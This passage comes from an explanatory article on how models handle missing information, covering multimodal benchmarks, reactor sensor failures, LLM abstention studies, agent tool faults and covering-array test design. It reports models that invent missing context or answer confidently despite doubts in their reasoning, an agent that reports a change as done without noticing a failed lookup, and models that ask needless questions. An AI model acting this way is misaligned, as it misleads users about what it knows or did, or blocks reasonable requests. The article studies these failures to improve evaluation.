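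A summary score can hide this ambiguity. Gu and colleagues average five tests into one robustness score. One test lowers the score if a model loses accuracy without the image. Another, which uses the questions that need the image, lowers the score if the model answers correctly without it. GPT-4o's refusals therefore hurt its result on one test and help it on the other.

### Checking questions one at a time

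A benchmark usually mixes several kinds of question, so a tester may want to know which questions need the image. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) run 14 models on each question under four conditions: with all the inputs, without the image, without the question text, and with only the answer options. The table shows four invented questions and the share of models that answer each one correctly.

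| Question | Options only | Image and options | Text and options | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 30% | 35% | 90% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 85% | 90% |
| C | 25% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Removing the image lowers the score by 55 points on question A and by no more than 10 on the others. Question B requires only the text, C can be answered from either the text or the image, and D can be answered from its options alone. Without the two left-hand columns, B and C would look identical.

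Zhang and colleagues turn these four results into four scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{either is enough} &= \min(p_{\text{image}}, p_{\text{text}}) - p_{\text{options}} \\
\text{image is enough} &= p_{\text{image}} - \max(p_{\text{text}}, p_{\text{options}}) \\
\text{text is enough} &= p_{\text{text}} - \max(p_{\text{image}}, p_{\text{options}}) \\
\text{both are needed} &= p_{\text{all}} - \max(p_{\text{image}}, p_{\text{text}})
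\end{aligned}
$$

Each question gets the label with the highest score. For question C, "either is enough" scores 55 points and no other label scores more than 5. Question D shows a weakness in this method, because its highest-scoring label is "both are needed", with 10 points, even though most models can answer the question from the options alone. Testers should therefore look at the options-only result as well as the label.

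Zhang and colleagues get the *p* values from a statistical model used in exam design, rather than from raw accuracy. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is, so a pool of weak models distorts the result less. They combine this with a separate estimate of how much information the image and text contain about the answer.

To check the labels, people answered 3,000 questions from three benchmarks. For each question, five people saw only the text and five saw only the image. A source counted as sufficient if most of the people who saw it answered correctly. The full method agreed with the human label on 61.3% of questions, compared with 41.5% for raw accuracy gaps and 25% for random labels. A tester could use the method to choose questions for closer inspection, but about four in ten of its labels would disagree with the human ones. The human labels are also uncertain,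 because the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

One question asks which object in a photograph has a green blanket on its back, and offers a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. People can answer from the text alone because the horse is the only option with a back to put a blanket on. They can also answer from the image and options because horses dominate the picture. The question is labelled "either is enough", but even this label can hide a shortcut, because people can answer without finding the blanket.

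The prompts required a single-letter answer, and any other reply counted as wrong. If a model declined to answer without the image, the question would therefore seem to depend on the image more than it does.

### When training with images makes a model worse without them

A model trained on both text and images can do worse when the images are removed than a model trained on text alone. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained nine kinds of network on three tasks: spotting hateful memes, classifying chest X-rays with their reports, and deciding whether a sentence is true of a photograph. They compared each network without its images to a text-only version. The text-only version had the higher average F1 score in all 27 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny.

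The largest difference came from a network that uses cross-attention, in which the text and image parts repeatedly draw on each other. On the photograph task, its F1 was 86.64 out of 100 with both inputs and 66.35 without the image. The text-only version scored 81.85. As with a missing blood test, the loss has two parts:

$$\underbrace{86.64 - 66.35}_{\text{total loss: } 20.29} = \underbrace{(86.64 - 81.85)}_{\text{not recovered: } 4.79} + \underbrace{(81.85 - 66.35)}_{\text{avoidable: } 15.50}$$

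Across all 27 comparisons, removing the image lowered the score by an average of 4.7 points, and the text-only version recovered 3.3 of those points. The score of 81.85 also shows that many of the sentences reveal the answer without the photograph. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that this data set has such clues, but they found the same pattern on data sets without them.

Their explanation is geometric. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix and responds more strongly to some directions in the input than to others. Sui and colleagues find the *k* directions that matter most in the jointly trained layer and in the matching text-only layer, and measure the average angle between the two sets:

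$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos \sigma_i\!\left(V_{\text{both}}^{\top} V_{\text{text}}\right)$$

The columns of each *V* are that layer's main input directions, and σ_i is the *i*th singular value, which is 1 when a pair of directions coincides. In the cross-attention network, the angle was about 16° in one of the layers that combine text and image, but only 2° in the final layer. Across the 27 comparisons, larger angles went with larger losses (correlation 0.91 after adjusting for differences between network families). The angle may not cause the loss, since a design that mixes its inputs more heavily could increase both.

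Sui and colleagues tested the idea by rotating one layer's main directions three quarters of the way toward the text-only version. This raised the cross-attention network's F1 from 66.35 to 74.41 when the image was missing, and lowered it by only 0.11 points when the image was present. This is decent evidence that the angle matters in this network, but the same edit did almost nothing for BLIP-2, a pretrained vision-language model.

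The edit also requires a trained text-only model, which already scores 81.85. An operator with room to store both models could switch to the text-only model when the image is missing. Another option is to train a single model both with and without images. This raised F1 to about 80 when the image was missing but lowered it by 0.9 points when the image was present. It also helped BLIP-2.

### Simple methods against specialised ones

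Researchers have designed many methods for handling missing modalities, including networks that generate the missing input from the others. Sui and colleagues compared three of these methods with a plain null token in the cross-attention network. The null token did better than all three on the memes and the X-rays, but two of the three beat it by more than four points on the photograph task.

*Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) reimplemented 19 published methods, mostly designed for complete inputs, and compared them with a baseline on nine data sets with up to 23 modalities, tuning each method. The baseline processes each modality separately, passes the results to a standard transformer, and masks out any missing modalities. No method had more than about a 30% probability of beating the baseline by over one percentage point.

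Their test of missing modalities is much smaller. It uses one hospital data set with blood tests, X-rays and heart recordings, and compares the baseline with three specialised methods. All four performed similarly at each missing rate. However, even with complete data, the baseline's AUROC was only about 0.65 (0.5 is guessing), so missing data could not lower it much and the methods had little room to differ. One of the three, IMDer, took about 14 times as long to train per pass through the data.

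Rheude and colleagues also note that, under the instructions in IMDer's public code, users start from a model trained on complete data and then train it with gaps. A developer whose records have gaps may not have the complete data to do this. The two studies are a good reason to try a mask, a null token or training with missing inputs before specialised methods, but they don't show that specialised methods never help.

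### Averages over missing patterns

With three modalities, a model can face seven combinations of available inputs. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that judge people's feelings from their words, voice and face in video clips. It covers 27 methods and four data sets. Each model must handle every combination with the same weights and may not be tuned to a known pattern of missing inputs, although two older methods needed an exception.

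The words matter far more than the voice and face. MMIN learns to fill in missing modalities. On a set of film reviews, its F1 for telling positive clips from negative ones was 85.0 with only the words and 52.3 with only the voice and face. A larger language model widened the gap, raising the words-only score to 88.4 and lowering the other to 40.5. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may make a system rely more on text. On a larger collection of clips, though, MMIN's gap was 13.6 points with either language model.

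Lin and colleagues also remove modalities at random. They summarise each method by its mean score across levels of missingness, which they call "competence", and the standard deviation of those scores, which they call "resilience", so a lower figure means more resilience. Both measures depend on which levels the tester includes. As with the share of clean accuracy retained, a model that only guesses can get a perfect score for resilience. Two models can also have the same mean and standard deviation even if one fails without the words and the other fails without the voice.

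Scores also depend on how a test defines "most severe". One version of the random test removes two of the three modalities from essentially every clip, and MMIN scores 59.0 on the film reviews. The other version's most severe setting removes at least one modality from each clip, and MMIN scores 67.3. In the harsher version, only about a third of the clips keep their words, so the average mostly combines good results on those clips with near-guesses on the rest. Reporting each combination of modalities separately would show this difference.

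### Sensors in a fusion reactor

The timing of a sensor failure also matters, because losing a few recent readings can matter more than losing many old ones. Gupta used data from MAST, a British experimental reactor that held hot plasma in a magnetic field. A disruption, a sudden loss of control over the plasma, can damage such a machine within milliseconds. The models receive 150 milliseconds of readings on 18 channels and forecast the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds later.

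Gupta first examined gaps in 300 real runs of the reactor. Two instruments that share a trigger were always missing for exactly the same share of a run, so a test that removed only one would not reproduce how they actually fail. Gupta then simulated six kinds of failure: readings lost at random, dead channels, loss of one category of instrument, gaps at different times, loss of linked instruments, and loss of the readings just before the forecast.

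For an LSTM, a network that reads the record step by step, the timing of the gap mattered most. Replacing the first 60% of the record with zeros had no effect on its error, but replacing the last 10% more than tripled it. An overall robustness score that averages the failures still ranked the LSTM second of four models. XGBoost ranked first, but Gupta only approximated the gaps for it by altering summary statistics, so its results aren't fully comparable.

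Removing the plasma current sensor raised the LSTM's error by 140%. Some of that increase may be avoidable, because engineers can calculate the current from other magnetic sensors. Operators of a US reactor, Alcator C-Mod, did this after its main current sensor failed, and their disruption predictor detected as many disruptions as before. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the remaining inputs lack the information. A model may also not be robust even if removing a sensor causes only a small drop.

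Gupta compared filling gaps with zeros, the channel's average in the training data, and the last valid reading. When half of the readings were missing at random, using the last valid reading removed almost all of the LSTM's extra error. It also worked well for very short gaps at the end of the record, but not for long ones, because old readings can't show a change that happened after the sensors failed. With the last half of the record missing, the LSTM's error was 1.55 with zeros and 1.88 with averages, both worse than the error of 1 from always guessing the average current.

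The models ranked differently when Gupta scored them on their alarms instead of their forecasting error. An alarm sounds when the forecast current falls below a set fraction of its average for that run. The table shows the share of 50 disruptions that each model detected in advance, first with complete data and then without the readings just before the forecast.

| Model | Complete data | Zeros | Channel average | Last valid reading |
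|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 52% | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| Transformer | 48% | 8% | 58% | 76% |
| Convolutional network | 60% | 46% | 30% | 78% |

For the LSTM, filling with averages gives a larger forecasting error than filling with zeros, but far more detections. The alarm depends only on whether the forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose the true current is 100 and the alarm sounds below 50. A forecast of 40 is wrong by 60 but sounds the alarm, while a forecast of 90 is wrong by only 10 and doesn't. A fill that lowers the forecasts can therefore increase both the error and the number of detections.

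It would also increase false alarms, which this test couldn't measure because all 50 runs ended in a disruption. An alarm that sounded constantly would score 100%. Five of the six results with averages or last valid readings are higher than the same model's result with complete data, which suggests the alarms sounded too easily. Gupta also chose the alarm thresholds using the test runs and trained each model only once.

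The results are good evidence that a tester should score the alarm separately from the forecast, but they don't establish which fill is best for alarms. Establishing that would require runs that ended normally and a threshold chosen on other data. Even with complete data, the average warning was only 12 to 15 milliseconds, and safely shutting down a large reactor takes 50 to 100.

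## What do language models and agents do when information is left out?

People often leave facts out of their requests to language models. Unlike a blank field in a form, a fact missing from a sentence can be hard to see, so the model has to detect the gap before it can handle it sensibly. An agent, a language model that acts through tools such as databases and web browsers, can also lose information partway through a task when a tool fails.

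### Making a request incomplete

A tester starts with a request that contains everything the model needs, then removes some of the information. Suppose a customer writes to an airline's AI agent: "Move Priya Shah's Tuesday flight to the 2 pm on Wednesday, as long as the fee is under £50." The agent can look up the fee.

| Method | Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a premise | The customer writes "as long as the fee isn't too high" | Report the fee and ask |
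| Remove the referent, the person or thing a word refers to | The customer writes "her flight" without naming anyone | Ask whose flight |
| Spread the facts over several turns | The customer mentions the £50 limit only in a second message | Confirm before making the change, then apply the limit |
| Withhold a tool's output | The fee lookup times out | Try again, then tell the customer |

In the third row, the model has all the information by the end, so the test shows whether it commits too early and whether it corrects itself.

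The number of plausible meanings that remain is a better measure of severity than the number of deleted facts, which was also a poor measure for blood tests. If there is only one flight on Wednesday, leaving out "2 pm" doesn't make the request ambiguous, while leaving out the name could leave thousands of possible passengers. A tester can estimate the number of meanings by showing the shortened request to several people and counting their different interpretations. Deleting a few details that don't matter also helps to catch a model that asks about every missing detail.

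For each response, an evaluator needs to record whether the model noticed the missing information, what it did, and whether the result was right. The three responses below are to the failed lookup, when the true fee is £40.

| Response | Noticed? | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't see the fee. Should I go ahead?" | Yes | Asked | Nothing changed yet |
| "I assumed the fee was £40 and moved the flight." | Yes | Stated an assumption | Right |
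| "Done! Priya flies at 2 pm on Wednesday." | No sign of it | Guessed | Right |

The third agent might have done the same if the fee had been £90. A tester who graded only the result would rate that guess above the question in the first row.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) brought together 20 data sets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*, and several later studies build on it. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The team made some of the other questions by taking maths and science problems that open with background information and deleting everything before the final question. Because this removes all the background at once, it tests only the two ends of the severity axis.

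The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger versions of the Llama model did little better than smaller ones.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they came from and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing context, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally made them abstain even less. A carefully written instruction increased abstention.

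Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, but later work found a similar pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They warned every model that information might be missing. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the ordinary models did better on unanswerable ones. That advantage came from four of the six pairs. Some of this difference could come from reasoning models being better at answering, rather than worse at abstaining.

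### Questions with the subject removed

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the words identifying who or what each was about, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models whose weights anyone can download answered both the original and altered versions.

| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
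|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification, refusal or blank | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models asked for clarification or refused on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. These rates cover different sets of questions, because each model answered some questions and not others. The fairer comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. The model was right only on the complete version in 97 of these cases, and only on the incomplete version in 20. If removing the referent had made no difference, the two counts should have been about equal. The net loss is 77 correct answers, or 16 percentage points.

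Even this understates the problem, because the answer key stayed the same. A model that answered "Apache" to the question about an unnamed chief was marked correct, although the user could have meant Sitting Bull.

The models also gave users little warning. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

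Sadi and colleagues probably discouraged questions by instructing the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and using the lowest available reasoning settings. The five models asked questions or refused to answer at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%, but guessing raised their error rates by different amounts. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

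The study's main result also depended on a late correction. The two human raters had agreed in marking replies that only asked for the missing information as answers, mostly wrong ones. A later check reclassified 238 replies to incomplete questions as abstentions. The final count of abstentions on those questions was 239, so without the check the study would have reported almost no requests for clarification and an error rate of about two thirds.

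### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't notice the gap, or because it notices and answers anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested for this by giving ten models the same 1,000 questions in two ways. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models almost always answered, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

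The first result overstates the models' ability, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would have identified 100% of the ambiguous ones. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest, but one finding still seems worth testing on newer systems. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the models answered more accurately but asked even fewer clarifying questions, although passages about three films called *Annie* don't show which one the user meant.

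Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, looked in the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed missing information. They first trained two open models by reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises, which raised abstention from 21.1% to 63.6% in one and from 18.6% to 52.7% in the other. The table splits the results after training, assuming that a model abstained only when it had noticed the missing premise.

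| Model | Noticed and abstained | Noticed but answered | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.6% | 14.2% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |

Most of the remaining failures happened because the model didn't detect that information was missing. If Qwen3 had abstained every time it did detect this, it would still have answered 22.2% of the questions it should have declined.

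Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, addresses both problems by making the model write down whether the question is answerable before it starts to solve it. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model has to stop there. Training rewards it for following this format, for acting on its own verdict, and for the outcome:

| | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise missing | 1 | Not possible | 0 |
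| Question complete | −1 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it abstains. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *q* that a premise is missing, and that it would solve the complete question with probability *a*. Abstaining earns 2*q* − 1 on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*a*, so abstaining pays when

$$q > \frac{1+a}{2+a}$$

The reward scores a needless refusal below a wrong answer, so a model that is certain it could solve the complete question should abstain only if it is more than two thirds sure that something is missing. That suits maths exercises better than medicine. Gu and colleagues cite medicine as a reason for the work and warn that an unsupported answer there can do more harm than a refusal. They report that the trained models abstained in nearly every case where they noticed a gap.

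Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then kept reasoning. Their training method penalises any reasoning after that point. In four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, it improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while the models remained about as good at answering complete questions. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to other kinds of missing information.

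They also tested 83 people, and every reasoning model was worse than the people at recognising when to abstain. However, the people saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a response. Su and Cardie's results suggest that asking directly whether a question can be answered makes missing information easier to spot, so the comparison probably favours people.

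### What users leave out

Testers choose which fact to delete, but users often leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) collects evidence of this from courts. In one survey, US judges and court clerks listed missing material facts among the recurring problems in documents from people without lawyers. In an experiment where members of the public and trained lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts, the public was worse at reporting the legally relevant details. Legal benchmarks, by contrast, give models facts that an expert has already selected and put in order.

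These facts are not missing at random, in the sense used for blank fields. The people least able to supply a fact may also be the least able to notice that an answer depends on it. A test that deletes random sentences from a lawyer's summary won't reproduce this pattern.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any source they liked. Given the full descriptions, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course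 of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Missing information explains part of this gap. In about half of the conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message contained only some of the relevant information. But participants also failed to use correct suggestions from the chatbots, so the trial doesn't show how much better they would have done with complete messages. It also used models from 2024. A repeat with current models could separate the two causes by adding a group whose first message gives the full description.

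### When asking is the mistake

A model that asks too many questions is a nuisance, and a high benchmark score can hide this problem. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable requests and 5% of answerable ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, 92% of its abstentions are justified. If only 2% of real requests are unanswerable, then out of 1,000 requests it will abstain correctly on 12 and needlessly on 49, so about four in five of its abstentions will be needless. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models' abstentions were mostly justified on their benchmark, but the justified share would fall wherever unanswerable requests are rarer than on the benchmark.

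Whether to ask depends on the stakes. If a default is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *W* and a question costs *C*, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,W > C$$

Suppose a user asks for a table "at seven" and means the evening 99% of the time. If a wrong booking would waste ten minutes of the user's time and a question would take half a minute, the agent should book the evening without asking, because guessing wastes only six seconds on average. With the same odds, it should ask before buying a non-refundable £300 ticket, unless the user would pay more than £3 to avoid the question. A question can also cause a longer delay when more people are asking, as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests showed.

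Often the best response is to answer and state the assumption. For the dog's medicine, a model can explain that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram, so a 10 kg dog needs 50 mg. This saves the owner follow-up questions and makes a mistake easier to catch, which lowers *W*. Benchmarks score such responses differently, though. AbstentionBench's definition of abstention includes caveats and partial answers, while Sadi and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it committed to any candidate. The same response could therefore raise a model's abstention rate in one study and lower it in the other.

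### Agents with failing tools

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and writing code. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks whose answer keys earlier researchers had checked.

The study measured robustness on three axes. For tool faults, software interfered with the agent's tool calls. For changed environments, the software kept the information but altered its form, for instance by renaming fields or turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM. For paraphrase, another model reworded the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The score on each axis is the share of baseline accuracy that the agent retains, capped at 1.

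The table summarises the leaderboards in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* and Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which cover 12 and 13 agents respectively.

| Benchmark | Axis | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Tool faults | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GAIA | Changed environment | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GAIA | Paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| τ-bench | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
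| τ-bench | Changed environment | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench | Paraphrase | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures well but remain sensitive to wording. They suggest that paraphrases hurt performance more on GAIA because its tasks are open-ended. A slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search, while an airline agent has only a few valid actions.

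The evidence on tool faults is weaker than the scores suggest, because few faults reached the agents. The software started a fault on 20% of calls, but their published code then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

An agent that makes ten calls during a task therefore has about a 19% chance of encountering any fault, whereas paraphrasing changed every instruction. The two scores can't be compared directly, just as level 3 blur can't be compared directly with level 3 noise.

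Most of the faults were also easy to notice. Nine in ten were timeouts, error codes or failed connections, which an agent can usually get past by trying again. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses, which an agent received on only about one call in 500. The faults didn't include old data that looks current or a tool that stays down for the whole task. The researchers acknowledge that the changes they made to the environment also cover only some of what agents meet in use.

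Some of the loss from paraphrasing could come from dropped facts. The model that wrote the paraphrases had instructions to keep every fact, but the automatic filter removed only formatting errors and very short paraphrases, so a paraphrase that left out a fact could have passed.

Because the robustness score is a share of clean accuracy, a weak agent can still score high. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that model completes only 20.5% of tasks but has an average robustness of 0.979. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% of tasks completed and an average robustness of 0.973. When the environment is changed, which is GPT-5.5's worst axis, GPT-5.5 still completes about 73% of tasks and Haiku about 19%.

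The cap at 1 causes a subtler error. If a perturbation has no effect but chance makes the ratio 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half, the capped scores average 0.975, which looks like a small loss. There are only 26 tasks, and failing one more lowers GPT-5.5's ratio by about 0.05, so many of the differences on the τ-bench leaderboard may be noise.

### Variation when nothing is missing

A model's answer can change even when no information is missing. Kelly and colleagues wrote easy questions in families of four versions, each containing all the necessary information, yet models often get one version wrong and the other three right. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one version.

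On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. The balance differs between models. GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time on one try and gets at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, so asking again hardly helps. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures are 83.8% and 90.9%.

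If a model's answer goes from right to wrong after a tester deletes a fact, the deletion may not be the cause, because answers can also vary between runs and with wording. The tester needs to run both the complete and incomplete versions several times to account for variation between runs. Testing a reworded version that keeps every fact shows how much of the change comes from wording alone.

More reasoning helped most on those of these complete questions that involved maths and procedures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of such families it got right on every try from 55.1% to 97.5%. In AbstentionBench, more reasoning made older models less likely to abstain. A developer who chose a reasoning setting by testing only on complete questions could miss that drawback.

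In 8% of the wrong answers, a model overlooked a detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed, and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model could overlook a missing detail in the same way, by recognising a familiar question and filling in the detail from memory.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines these kinds of test for agents. It describes reliability as a surface *R*(*k*, ε, λ), where *k* is the number of repeated runs, ε is the strength of the changes to the request, and λ is the level of tool faults. The faults include timeouts, partial responses and changes in data format. The benchmark scores an agent by the final state of the system the agent worked on, so two differently worded replies count as equal if, for example, both leave the customer booked on the right flight.

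## How can combinations of perturbations be tested without running them all?

Each new axis multiplies the number of configurations. With six severities per axis, including zero, the total grows from 216 on three axes to 1,296 on four.

| Perturbations applied | Three axes | Four axes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 15 | 20 |
| Two | 75 | 150 |
| Three | 125 | 500 |
| Four | | 625 |
| Total | 216 | 1,296 |

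Testing all 216 configurations of the three-axis map on 10,000 images takes 2.16 million runs of the model. If the order of the perturbations matters, there are 916 configurations. Order can matter because blurring a photograph smooths out noise that is already there, but not noise added afterwards.

Testers have to account for combinations because one cause often produces several perturbations. A storm can darken a scene, put water on the lens and cut off a radio signal. To avoid running every combination, testers can choose a small set to run or predict the results of those they don't run.

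### Covering arrays

A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of settings, for any two axes, appears at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three axes, or any four. The US standards agency NIST gives an array of five tests for four on-off settings. Here it is applied to a hospital model with four inputs that can go missing:

| Test | Blood test | X-ray | Heart monitor | Doctor's notes |
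|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| 2 | Present | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 3 | Missing | Present | Missing | Missing |
| 4 | Missing | Missing | Present | Missing |
| 5 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Present |

In any two columns, all four combinations of present and missing appear. Testing every pattern would take 16 tests. The savings grow quickly with the number of inputs. The early-warning score with 13 optional inputs has 8,192 patterns of missing data, but *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) collects results showing that seven tests can cover every pair of inputs, 16 can cover every three and 32 can cover every four. For four axes with six severities each, *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest pairwise array has 37 tests,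 against 1,296 configurations. Programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), generate these arrays automatically.

If a fault appears whenever two particular settings occur together, a pairwise array will trigger it. For example, if the hospital's software crashes whenever the blood test and the X-ray are both missing, it will crash in tests 4 and 5. Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three, four, or more factors, up to about six. NIST therefore warns that covering pairs alone isn't enough.

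The guarantee is weaker for AI models, because adding a third perturbation can change how a model responds to the other two. A model might guess when two inputs are missing but abstain when three are. That model would pass all five tests above, since none of them removes exactly two inputs.

A covering array also doesn't provide a robustness map. If accuracy falls to 60% in test 4, the cause could be any of the three missing inputs or some combination of them, and no test in the array removes just one input. Slides from NIST (2016) contrast covering arrays with the orthogonal arrays of classical experiments, in which every combination appears equally often. That balance helps average out the other factors when estimating the effect of one. Covering arrays drop this balance to reduce the number of tests, which makes sense when each test can only pass or fail. *Systematic Training and Testing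 for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a set, so even 100% coverage doesn't indicate how often the model fails.

### Covering arrays on image-and-text models

Measuring what a small set of tests misses requires running the full set as well. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M³-Test* for four open models that answer questions about photographs. They used 1,500 questions, five kinds of image perturbation and five kinds of text perturbation, each at four severities. They tested every question 40 times with a single perturbation and 400 times with one image and one text perturbation together.

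Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, answered 540 and 658 questions correctly, respectively, in the clean test and all 40 single-perturbation tests. They got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong in at least one combination of perturbations. On average, they got each affected question wrong in only about seven of its 400 combinations, so they failed only about 0.5% and 0.4% of all the combined tests on these questions. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" with mild blur alone and with a few misread characters in the question alone, but answered "brown" when both were present.

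These failures are unlikely to be random variation between runs. When Wan and Wang reran the tests, about 90% of the failed ones failed again, while fewer than 1% of the matching passed ones failed.

They then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to run. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
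| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Most severe first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often made other models fail | 80% | 80% |

The arrays treat the kind of image perturbation, its severity, the kind of text perturbation and its severity as four separate factors. They cover every combination of values for any two factors, but a failure may occur only when all four have particular values. Many of their tests also use mild perturbations, where failures are rarer.

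Testing only the most severe combinations also misses some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 pairings of image and text perturbation at full severity, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed at a milder setting. This is partly because the software places typos afresh at each level, so a mild version can damage a word that the severe version leaves intact. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the percentages could be quite different for larger ones.

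### Predicting a combination from its parts

Suppose a model is 100% accurate on clean photographs, 90% in low light, 80% with blur and 70% with noise. If surviving one perturbation has no bearing on surviving the others, its accuracy under all three is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$$

The three single tests would then be enough to predict every combination.

This plain product works only when clean accuracy is close to 100%. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 82.2% and three perturbations have no effect on it. Each single test gives 82.2%, and the product predicts 55.5% for the combination, because it counts the model's ordinary errors three times. The correction is to multiply the shares of clean accuracy retained:

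$$R(a,b,c) \approx R_0 \times \frac{R(a)}{R_0} \times \frac{R(b)}{R_0} \times \frac{R(c)}{R_0} = \frac{R(a)\,R(b)\,R(c)}{R_0^2}$$

Here *R₀* is clean accuracy. The prediction for the three harmless perturbations is now 82.2%, which is correct. In the first example, a clean accuracy of 95% would raise the prediction from 50.4% to 55.8%.

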